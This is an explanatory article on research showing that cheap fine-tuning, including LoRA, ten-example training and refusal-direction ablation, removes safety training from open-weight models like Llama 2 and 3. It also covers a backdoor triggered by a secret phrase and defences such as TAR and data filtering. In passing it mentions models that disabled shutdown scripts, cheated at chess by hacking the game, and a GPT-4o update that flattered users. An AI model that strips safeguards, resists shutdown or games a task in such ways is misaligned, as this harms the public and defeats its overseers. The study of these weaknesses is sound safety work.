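# Palisade Research and the studies that removed safety fine-tuning from open-weight models

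## Open weights, safety fine-tuning and Palisade Research

A trained large language model is mostly a very big file of numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and let the public use the model only through a website or a paid interface. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change.

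Developers usually give a model extra training after the main run to teach it to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety fine-tuning. In October 2023, three papers reported that people who have a model's weights can undo this training at very little cost. Two came from Palisade Research, a small American nonprofit, and used Meta's Llama 2-Chat models. BadLlama, the first, reported a cost of under $200. In the second, Simon Lermen and colleagues did the same to a much larger model, also for under $200. In the third paper, Qi and colleagues, a group led from Princeton, needed only a handful of training examples. A stripped model, as the result is called, answers requests that the original would have refused.

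### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

*Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, explains that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it after launch. The developer can also see who uses the model and for what. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of these controls.

Filters are the first safeguard that open-weight models lose. A company selling access to a closed model often runs separate software that reads the user's request and the model's answer and can block either. A developer can publish such filters with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model on their own machine.

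The developer also cannot see that user. With a closed model, the company can check customers' identities, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that after an open release the developer can neither notice misuse nor trace a particular case back to its source. Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, wrote these guidelines with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models itself, so a developer of open models shares this assessment.

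A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them afterwards. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, every existing copy would still work, and a corrected version would help only those who chose to install it.

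After a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguards that remain are those trained into them. The developer can try to keep dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model never learns it, or can train the finished model to refuse harmful requests. Meta relied on refusal training in 2023.

### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat to refuse

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe the training in unusual detail. The company first trained base models, which only continue a piece of text, on 2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). It deliberately left toxic text in the data because a model that has seen hate speech is easier to turn into a hate speech detector, and because aggressive filters can accidentally remove text about some demographic groups. The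 paper acknowledges that, as a result, the base models needed further safety work before anyone deployed them.

Llama 2-Chat is the version that got this work, in three steps.

Meta first trained the model on demonstrations of safe answers. Annotators wrote prompts designed to draw out harmful answers on subjects such as terrorism, human trafficking, eating disorders and bad medical advice. They then wrote the answers the model should give, and Meta fine-tuned the model to make such answers more likely. After a few thousand demonstrations, the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so Meta moved on to the next step.

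The second step was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators again wrote a provoking prompt, but now they compared two answers from the model and picked the safer one. Meta used these choices to train a separate safety reward model, a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Its training minimises the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_c$ is the answer the annotator chose, $y_r$ is the answer they rejected, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the chosen answer scores two points above the rejected one, the quantity is about 0.13. If it scores two points below, the quantity is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores toward the opposite order. Meta also subtracted a margin inside the brackets. It used a larger margin for pairs that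 annotators thought were clearly different, to force their scores further apart.

Meta had the 70-billion-parameter model produce several answers to each prompt, then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. It also trained the smaller models on these selected answers. In the last round Meta added a second algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which has the model generate one answer at a time and adjusts the weights toward higher scores as it goes. A separate reward model scored helpfulness because helpfulness and safety conflict when, for example, a user requests detailed instructions for a bomb.

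In the third step, context distillation, Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before an adversarial prompt, which tends to produce a safer answer. It then trained the model to give that answer to the prompt alone, so that the model would be cautious without the reminder. Because this sometimes made good answers vague, Meta kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

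Meta collected 27,540 written demonstrations and a little over 1.4 million comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat for helpfulness and safety. More than 350 people attacked successive versions, and the number of successful attacks per person per hour on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to attack it enough. Human raters judged answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts and found that Llama 2-Chat broke the safety rules about as often as ChatGPT or less often, although Touvron and colleagues warn that the rules probably favoured their own model.

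In one example from the paper, an early version of the model wrote a serviceable scam email asking for $10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model declined and explained why scams are wrong. Meta had trained it to respond differently to the request, but no part of the procedure aimed to delete its ability to write the email.

Meta also published the base models, which had no refusal training, so a determined misuser could have started from those. But a base model only continues text and needs further training before it reliably follows instructions. The chat model already had that training. In the summer of 2023, it was still an open question whether someone could cheaply remove the chat model's refusals while keeping its ability to follow instructions.

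### Marginal risk and capability thresholds

Meta believed that open release, "when done safely, will be a net benefit to society". Several arguments support this view. Researchers who study the inner workings of models often need the weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to an outside company, and speakers of a language that big developers neglect can fine-tune a model for it. Tse and colleagues add that open weights keep a few rich firms from controlling the field.

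The 2023 studies contribute to a dispute over two questions that people often confuse. One is whether today's open-weight models do more good than harm. The other is whether models above a capability threshold, meaning some level of dangerous ability, should stay closed. A person can consistently answer yes to both, and much of the argument is about where the threshold should be and how close current models are to it.

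The useful measure of a released model's danger is marginal risk: the harm it makes possible beyond what search engines, closed models and existing open models already allow. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, said in April 2024 in Filan's podcast interview *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* that if something takes five seconds to find on Google and two seconds to get from Llama, the difference does not matter. To find cases where it does matter, researchers can give one group of people the usual resources and another group the same resources plus the model, and see which gets further with a dangerous task. Marginal risk also depends on which models are already available. Once one capable model is in circulation, another of equal ability adds little risk, while a much stronger one may add a great deal.

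Risk thresholds are less settled. Tse and colleagues report that no one has yet defined thresholds specific to open-weight models. They argue for more caution than with closed models, where filters and restricted access reduce some of the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards. The issue is pressing because closed developers have reported that their models are approaching critical levels of risk, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that lag holds, an open model will reach any given level of risk within about a year of the first closed one.

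The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor them, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that widespread catastrophic misuse has not happened so far and warns against taking this as evidence of safety. That warning seems slightly too strong, because the absence of such misuse is some evidence about the safety of models already in circulation, though it is poor evidence about much more capable ones.

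The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the removal of safeguards as much easier with open weights than with closed models. If that is right, a developer estimating the marginal risk of a release, or checking a model against a threshold, has to consider what the model can do once its refusals are removed, as they were in these studies, because the published version's refusals would hardly matter to a motivated misuser.

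### Palisade Research and its 2023 project

Palisade was founded in 2023 and had a budget of $1.5 million for 2024, according to *Palisade Research*, Impala's entry in a database of nonprofits. Palisade's donation page, also titled *Palisade Research*, still states its original purpose, which is to study the offensive capabilities of current AI systems to understand the risk of "losing control to AI systems forever".

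Ladish came to this work from computer security. Through his consultancy, Gordian, he helped build the information security programme at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to SCAI's *Jeffrey Ladish* (2025), a biography on a Singapore government site. Before that, he spent a year or two on biosecurity policy at Stanford. His security work is relevant to the 2023 papers because a thief who steals a model's weights can change them, just as a member of the public who downloads them can. Ladish made this link when he spoke to Filan, and argued that a developer cannot count on any guardrail once someone else has the weights.

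Palisade Research wants its work to influence policy, which is relevant when weighing that work. On an undated recruiting page, it lists its aims as raising policymakers' awareness of AI risks and slowing "potentially dangerous research". It now describes itself as investigating AI's offensive cyber capabilities and whether people can control frontier models, with the mission of helping people and institutions avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, it reported briefing dozens of policymakers over the past year, including members of Congress, and planned to help draft policy proposals. Its later research has mostly concerned AI agents, including models that disabled shutdown scripts, cheated at chess by hacking the game and competed in hacking contests.

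Anthropic is also a former client of Ladish's. It favours keeping frontier models closed, while Meta favours open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Palisade's first target was a Meta model. None of this makes a measured refusal rate wrong, and the Princeton-led group reached the same basic result separately. An organisation's aims can more easily influence which demonstrations it chooses and how much danger it reads into them.

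The project began in MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior AI safety researchers with senior ones. Ladish mentored there in the summer of 2023, and his fellows included Simon Lermen and Pranav Gade. Llama 1 was then the obvious model to work on. Meta had given its weights only to researchers who applied, but somebody leaked them publicly within a couple of weeks. Because Llama 1 was a base model with no refusals to remove, the group turned to Alpaca, a derivative that a Stanford team had fine-tuned to follow instructions and refuse some harmful ones. They set out to remove its refusals while keeping its ability to follow instructions. Ladish remembered thinking "I know what we're doing now" when Llama 2 came out a few weeks later.

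Llama 2-Chat was a much better test because nobody could blame carelessness at Meta if the model's refusals could still be removed. Ladish said Mark Zuckerberg had promised that safety would be a priority this time, and he thought the Llama team had done "a pretty decent job" of the fine-tuning.

Ladish told Filan that most people would have guessed that someone with the weights could cheaply reverse the safety training, but that as far as he knew no one had tried it. He wanted to know for certain, and above all to be able to say clearly in public that it is a basic property of these systems that anyone with the weights can easily remove the safeguards. He drew an immediate implication about misuse and another about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. If so little work could undo safety fine-tuning, he doubted that fine-tuning would be enough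 to align a far more capable system.

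## The 2023 experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

### Stripping the 13-billion-weight model

The Palisade group started with the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat and removed its safety training with ordinary fine-tuning, which can adjust every weight in a model. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) tested the resulting model, also called BadLlama, on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions that another group had released earlier that year. The original model refused 99.03% of the instructions and BadLlama refused 2.11%. When given three attempts at each instruction, BadLlama refused none.

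People could already download models built to have no guardrails. WizardLM-uncensored, the top-ranked "uncensored" model built on Llama 2 13B, refused 13.26% of the AdvBench instructions, or 2.11% when given three attempts. BadLlama refused less than WizardLM-uncensored, even though it started as a model that Meta had worked hard to make safe.

Gade and colleagues acknowledged that AdvBench is a weak test. Twenty-four of its instructions are variations on how to build a bomb, and few cover biological weapons or other large-scale harms. They had also counted refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I cannot". They therefore built their own test, RefusalBench, with 783 prompts in seven categories, including weapons, cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. They wrote the first prompts by hand and had GPT-4 produce about ten variants of each. Three contractors then judged whether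 each answer was a refusal, without knowing which model had produced it. The contractors disagreed in 3% of cases, which the researchers settled. Llama 2-Chat refused almost everything, and WizardLM-uncensored followed 60 to 80% of the instructions, depending on the category. BadLlama followed about 99.5% in most categories and 90% for hate speech.

A model that doesn't refuse may still not help, for example if it answers a milder question than the one in the prompt. To catch this, one evaluator rated every answer as completely unhelpful (0), moderately helpful (0.5) or very helpful (1). BadLlama's average ratings fell between moderately and very helpful, and were higher than WizardLM-uncensored's in every category. When a contractor ranked the models' answers to each prompt, BadLlama ranked highest in every category except hate speech. The ratings and the rankings each came from one person,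 and the paper reports no check of whether the answers were correct. On eight general benchmarks, BadLlama did slightly worse than the original model on most and slightly better on one.

The paper's cost comparison uses Meta's figures. Training the 13-billion-weight model took 368,640 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one training chip), or about $553,000 at $1.50 an hour. Making BadLlama cost under $200, so the original training cost more than 2,700 times as much. This ratio shows how much a misuser saves by starting from a published model instead of training one. It does not compare the cost of removing safeguards with the cost of installing them, because the $553,000 excludes the work of the annotators and testers who made the model safe. Gade and colleagues give no figure for that work.

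### One GPU for the largest model

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed the safety fine-tuning from a model five times larger. They kept the cost down by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique for customising models.

Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers, $x$, by a matrix of weights, $W$, to get a new list, $h = Wx$. Ordinary fine-tuning changes $W$ itself. LoRA freezes $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

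$$h = Wx + BAx$$

The matrix $A$ is short and wide and $B$ is tall and narrow, so their product has the same shape as $W$, but together they contain far fewer numbers to train. A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 has about 67 million entries. If $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns (a "rank" of 8), the two together have about 131,000 entries, or one for every 512 in $W$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes it. The group also stored the frozen weights at lower precision, which saved enough memory to train the 70-billion-weight model on a single GPU. The resulting add-on is a small file that others can download and attach to their own copy of the model.

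The whole project, including generating the training data, again cost less than $200. The stripped 70-billion-weight model refused 5 of the 520 AdvBench instructions and 5 of the 783 RefusalBench prompts. Llama 2-Chat 70B had refused 744 of the RefusalBench prompts. A human annotator read the stripped model's RefusalBench answers to find refusals that the automatic phrase search had missed. For a tougher comparison than the untouched model, the researchers also tried a simple jailbreak, a way of wording prompts to get around refusals, on Llama 2-Chat. It still refused 35 to 55% of the AdvBench instructions, so fine-tuning removed many more refusals than the jailbreak did.

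General ability barely changed. The score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, rose from 0.62 to 0.63. The score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, rose from 0.82 to 0.83. A later version of the paper added Mixtral, another open-weight model, whose scores on both tests fell by less than one percentage point.

Lermen and colleagues withheld the weights, the training data and their exact methods, as the BadLlama paper had, so both results are hard to reproduce exactly. By April 2024 Ladish thought the secrecy mattered less, and told Filan that many others had since published ways to remove safety fine-tuning.

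### Ten examples, and harmless data

The Princeton-led paper appeared before both of Palisade's, which cite it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, which has 7 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model from OpenAI. OpenAI let customers upload examples, fine-tuned the model on its own servers and gave them access to the result, so the weights never left the company.

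For both models, the researchers supplied examples that each consisted of a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. Fine-tuning looks for the change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, that makes the target answers as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\big)$$

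Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $m$ for the number of examples. If the model gives a target answer a probability of 1%, that example adds about 4.6 to the sum, and at 90% it adds about 0.1. The formula is the same whether the target answer is good or bad, so a developer can use it to train a model to refuse requests, and a customer can use it to train the model to comply with them.

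The researchers tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's rules on prohibited uses. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that got a 5. Four of the researchers also scored 400 answers to check GPT-4's scoring. Their ratings agreed well with GPT-4's on whether an answer was harmful (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on the exact score (0.54).

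| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

*Harmfulness rates before and after fine-tuning, from Qi and colleagues. The starting rates differ because the tests used different system prompts.*

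Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training for less than $0.20. The same examples raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 0.3% to 50.0% after five updates to its weights. OpenAI screened customers' training data, but as far as the researchers know, none of their attacks triggered its checks. They disclosed their findings to OpenAI before publishing. Fine-tuning on ten examples with no toxic content also raised the rate of harmful responses, to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama.

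The most surprising of the three results is probably that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful. A company that fine-tuned a model on such data for a tutoring app could weaken the model's refusals without noticing. The damage was worst for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. It was much smaller than the damage from deliberate attacks, and most answers to harmful requests still did not get the worst score.

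Qi and colleagues then added examples of refusals to the training data. Mixing 100 of these with the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still more than ten times the original model's 1.8%. For Alpaca, 1,000 safety examples lowered the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%. OpenAI can require such a mixture because it runs the training, whereas someone who has downloaded Llama's weights can leave the safety examples out. Testing a model after fine-tuning can also miss harmful behavior. The researchers trained one version to comply only when a secret phrase appeared in the request. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% with the phrase.

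### Willingness and useful answers

All three papers found that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, and they showed this across three families of models (Llama 2-Chat, Mixtral and GPT-3.5), several sizes and different kinds of fine-tuning. Gade and colleagues also mention a separate group, Yang and colleagues, who fine-tuned the two smaller Llama 2-Chat models on 100 harmful examples and got harmful answers to at least 98.5% of 200 test questions, so a mistake by one team is unlikely to explain the result. Palisade's papers have better evidence that a model keeps its general abilities after its safety training is removed, and only they cover the largest Llama 2-Chat model. Only Qi and colleagues tested a closed model or examined whether fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident.

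It is harder to tell from these figures how much a stripped model helps a misuser, because a refusal rate measures only willingness. A model that agrees to every request and gets every answer wrong would have a refusal rate of 0%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed that measuring only refusal can mislead when evaluating jailbreaks. They had people rate 1,361 answers from 1 to 5 for how fully the model had complied with a harmful request, rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, and compared them with several automatic measures. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order.

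In a more recent test, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*) found a wider gap after translating 50 AdvBench requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by phrase matching, but only 2.7% of the time when another model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. For one of the three models they tested, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed merely translated the request back into English.

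Both studies concern prompt-based jailbreaks, though, and fine-tuning seems to reduce the quality of answers much less. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, so that they could check accuracy after breaking the refusals. Some jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92%. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), fine-tuning caused almost no loss in those tests, and the loss from jailbreaks shrinks as models become more capable. Souly and colleagues added a model with its safety training removed to their study because it often gave high-quality harmful answers, which the jailbreaks rarely got from the other models.

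Qi and colleagues scored the same GPT-3.5 Turbo answers by phrase matching and with a GPT-4 judge, which allows a direct check of phrase matching. After training on 100 harmful examples, phrase matching counted 90.9% of answers as harmful and the judge 91.8%. After training on ten, the figures were 77.0% and 88.8%, so phrase matching understated the harm, partly because some harmful answers came with a warning that the activity was illegal. After training on Alpaca, phrase matching overstated it, at 44.6% against the judge's 31.8%. In one case it counted as harmful, the researchers had requested a scientific-looking article linking vaccines to autism, and the model wrote one concluding that there is no such link. Palisade's AdvBench figures are therefore probably a fair guide to how often its stripped models complied, especially since human readers got similar results on RefusalBench.

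The GPT-4 judge gives its top score only to answers that fulfil the request, but it cannot test whether instructions would work, so a top score does not show that an answer is accurate. Qi and colleagues describe their assessment of harm as "somewhat conceptual" and leave the realism and scale of the harm to experts in each field. Their attacks also reduced some of the model's ability. On MT-Bench, which rates general conversation from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples and to 6.62 after fine-tuning on the ten non-toxic ones. Ladish told Filan that BadLlama would answer anything but was "just not that smart", so it was not much help for many purposes.

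### Why removal costs so little

Ladish's explanation is that a model gets its abilities from its original training, which includes plenty of examples of people behaving badly. He says safety training mostly teaches the model not to use these abilities, without removing them, so a few examples of compliance get it to use them again. The experiments fit this well, since ten examples cannot have taught Llama how to answer harmful requests in 11 categories and the ability must have been there already. Lermen and colleagues also tested 103 copyright requests, a category absent from their training data, and the stripped model answered most of them, although many of the requests were fairly harmless.

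Filan objected that if refusing is such a shallow behaviour, it should also be easy to install. Ladish replied that it may be "shallow over a pretty large surface area", since a model has to refuse in every language and format a user might try. He also admitted he had no good explanation of the mechanism.

Filan seems to be partly right. In the 2023 experiments, 100 examples of refusals offset most of the effect of 100 harmful examples, so teaching a model a rough habit of refusing takes fairly few examples. Making the refusals precise probably takes more work. Meta wanted a model that refuses under determined attack and still helps with everything else, while someone misusing the model doesn't need either.

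Qi and colleagues had suggested that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes", and some of them later tested the idea in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). They compared base models with their safety-trained versions and found that the two differ mainly in the first few tokens of an answer to a harmful request. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. These opening words account for much of the effect of safety training. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers start with a refusal.

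The training method helps to explain this. Annotators rarely write answers that begin helping with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that the reward model would penalise, so it gets little training on them. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the first few tokens changed most, and the attack's success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six adjustments. When they limited changes to those tokens during fine-tuning, the safety training lasted longer. This is stronger evidence than the comparisons alone because the researchers manipulated the supposed cause. It comes from Llama 2 and Gemma models, however, and other models may differ.

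Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer an explanation based on dataset size. They treat a model as a compressor of its training data and derive that further training worsens its fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Safety data is tiny next to the original training text, so the model's fit to it worsens first. They found the predicted rebound toward pretrained behavior in several types of model, and it was stronger in larger ones. The derivation relies on heavy simplifications, such as a vocabulary of only two tokens, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

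Neither account explains very well why harmless data does damage. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes that training on an unrelated task at first moves the weights in directions that barely affect safety. It suggests that further training starts to change the weights that safety depends on, and the damage then grows quickly.

How fine-tuning removes safety training is still an open question. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) point out that most explanations describe changes in either the weights or the model's answers, and few connect the two. They also found that a model that has lost its safety training relearns it faster than it first learned it. Some trace of the training must therefore survive, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training is a thin layer that fine-tuning strips off.

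## Later tests: cheaper removal and attempts to prevent it

### Llama 3 in minutes

Meta's further safety work on Llama 3, released in April 2024, did not make refusals harder to remove. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), the third paper in Palisade's series, reports removing the safety fine-tuning from the 8-billion-parameter version in about one minute and from the 70-billion-parameter version in about 30 minutes, each on a single GPU. The slowest method, an optimised form of LoRA, took 5 minutes and cost less than $0.50 for the smaller model, and 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for the larger.

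Volkov compared three methods. The first was LoRA, and the second was a newer kind of fine-tuning that trains 10 to 30 times fewer parameters. The third involves no training and relies on a discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a single pattern in a model's internal activity largely controls whether the model refuses a request.

| Test | 8B original | 8B stripped | 70B original | 70B stripped |
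|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 3.6% | 96.4–98.2% | 7.1% | 96.4–100% |
| Cybercrime | 17.9% | 86.6–94.0% | 38.8% | 80.6–100% |
| Misinformation | 23.1% | 92.3–96.9% | 40.0% | 78.5–96.9% |
| Copyright | 27.0% | 2.0–27.0% | 33.0% | 1.0–38.0% |
| Exam questions (correct) | 58.0% | 56.0–59.3% | 72.3% | 72.8–74.3% |
| School maths (correct) | 76.0% | 67.6–71.4% | 91.6% | 83.8–92.5% |

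*Results from Volkov, with the range across the three methods. The first four rows give the attack success rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.*

Volkov warns that the attack success rate counts attempts, so a model that writes malware that doesn't run can still score a success. In the copyright row, HarmBench counts an answer only if the model reproduces the protected text correctly, and removing the safety fine-tuning raised that score little or not at all. This hints that counting attempts may inflate the other scores. The comparison is loose because reciting a text depends on what a model has memorised, but no other row requires a correct answer to a harmful request. Volkov describes the loss of general ability as minimal, which fits the exam scores better than the maths scores. The maths scores fell by about 8 points in the worst cases, although he used shortened benchmarks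 and some of the drop may be noise.

Volkov also estimated that removing safety fine-tuning from a model about as capable as Llama 3 8B took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is extrapolated from a smaller model. Part of the drop came from models getting smaller, because the first Llama needed 65 billion weights to reach the exam score that Llama 3 reached with 8 billion. He expected costs to fall by another factor of 2 to 10 in 2025. That forecast is hard to check, because later reports of quick removal give no comparable costs.

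A new version was due on 12 August 2024, with reproducible tests and a comparison of answer quality against the original Llama 3. The July version has not been updated and includes neither.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

By 2026 researchers had proposed dozens of ways to improve tamper resistance, meaning how well a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights. Most teams chose their own attacks and metrics. They often reported that their defences withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but outside testers broke the best of them within several hundred.

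*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test to settle such disagreements. The researchers used nine methods to tamper with each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, which had 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Six of the methods train the model on harmful examples, for instance in several languages or combined with jailbreak wording, and two fine-tune it on harmless data. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing the weights. The researchers tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and method and kept the most harmful result.

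They measured harm with Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT score. A judge model gives refusals a 0 and rates other answers from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing they are. It does not check whether the answers are true.

All 21 models had a worst case above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective method, which trained the model on harmful requests phrased as a particular kind of jailbreak, averaged 0.84. Plain LoRA, the technique from 2023, averaged 0.81, so someone misusing a model in 2026 would have lost little by using it. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, as Qi and colleagues had found.

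These results count only if the tampered models still work, so Hossain and colleagues rejected any setting that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, by more than 10%. Without that cap, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B answered 18% of the exam questions correctly, down from 59%, and would probably be little use to a criminal. The cap is only a rough guard because the exam does not measure skill at any dangerous task. However, when MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores for conversation, maths, coding and following instructions usually fell too.

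Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of runs. LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Llama 3 70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for Llama 3 8B, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

The benchmark also offers evidence on whether misusers would do better to start from a base model. After tampering, the Llama 3 chat versions were slightly more harmful than the base versions. Both refused about equally often, but the chat versions wrote better answers. For Qwen3, the base versions were more harmful, though the worst cases differed only modestly. Neither result suggests that refusal training protects a model much once someone has tampered with its weights.

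### Training a model to resist

Most defences work by rehearsal. One of the best known, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the attack would have achieved less. In outline, the training minimises

$$L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change that the simulated attacker makes to the published weights, $\theta$. The first term is small when the published model does ordinary tasks well. The second is small when the model still behaves safely after the attack. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. This defense can fail when a real attacker chooses a $\Delta\theta$ that the developer did not simulate.

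Other defences target the model's internal activity. Circuit breaking retrains the model to keep this activity the same for harmless text but make it as different as possible from the original for harmful text, which scrambles the information the model would need to answer. Latent adversarial training pushes the activity toward harmful answers and trains the model to behave safely anyway.

Hossain and colleagues' 21 models included five versions of Llama 3 8B published by the developers of such defences. The undefended model's worst case was 0.88. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, lowered this only to 0.87, although it did somewhat better when the fine-tuning data was harmless. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, against about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that gap arose because the TAR model didn't follow the requested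 answer format, but more lenient marking raised its score only to 24%. The other three defences gave no clear protection.

A second automatic judge gave results more favorable to TAR, with an average score of 0.41 across malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. Some of that gap may be real resistance, but a model that has lost so much ability would also give vaguer and less convincing answers to harmful requests.

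The researchers then applied seven defences themselves, each to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a much weaker attack, which allowed at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After careful tuning, one defence cut Qwen3-8B's score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might help a company that runs its customers' fine-tuning itself, but someone who holds the weights can train for longer.

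Hossain concluded in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences do not appear strong enough to guarantee a released model's safety once others can modify it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports tests in which two defences, one of them TAR, also failed against attacks that involve no fine-tuning, and concludes that robust safety requires removing the harmful knowledge itself.

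### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing knowledge from a finished model is hard, as Casper and colleagues point out, so keeping the model from learning it is more promising.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full set of text and others on the same set without documents related to biological threats. A keyword search approved more than 90% of the documents. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed some of the rest, and the whole process used less than 1% as much computing power as training. To avoid working with dangerous material, the researchers tested the models on related but harmless biology.

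The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of this test, and their scores in other subjects did not suffer. The researchers then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Circuit breaking, by contrast, quickly stopped working even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary Wikipedia articles.

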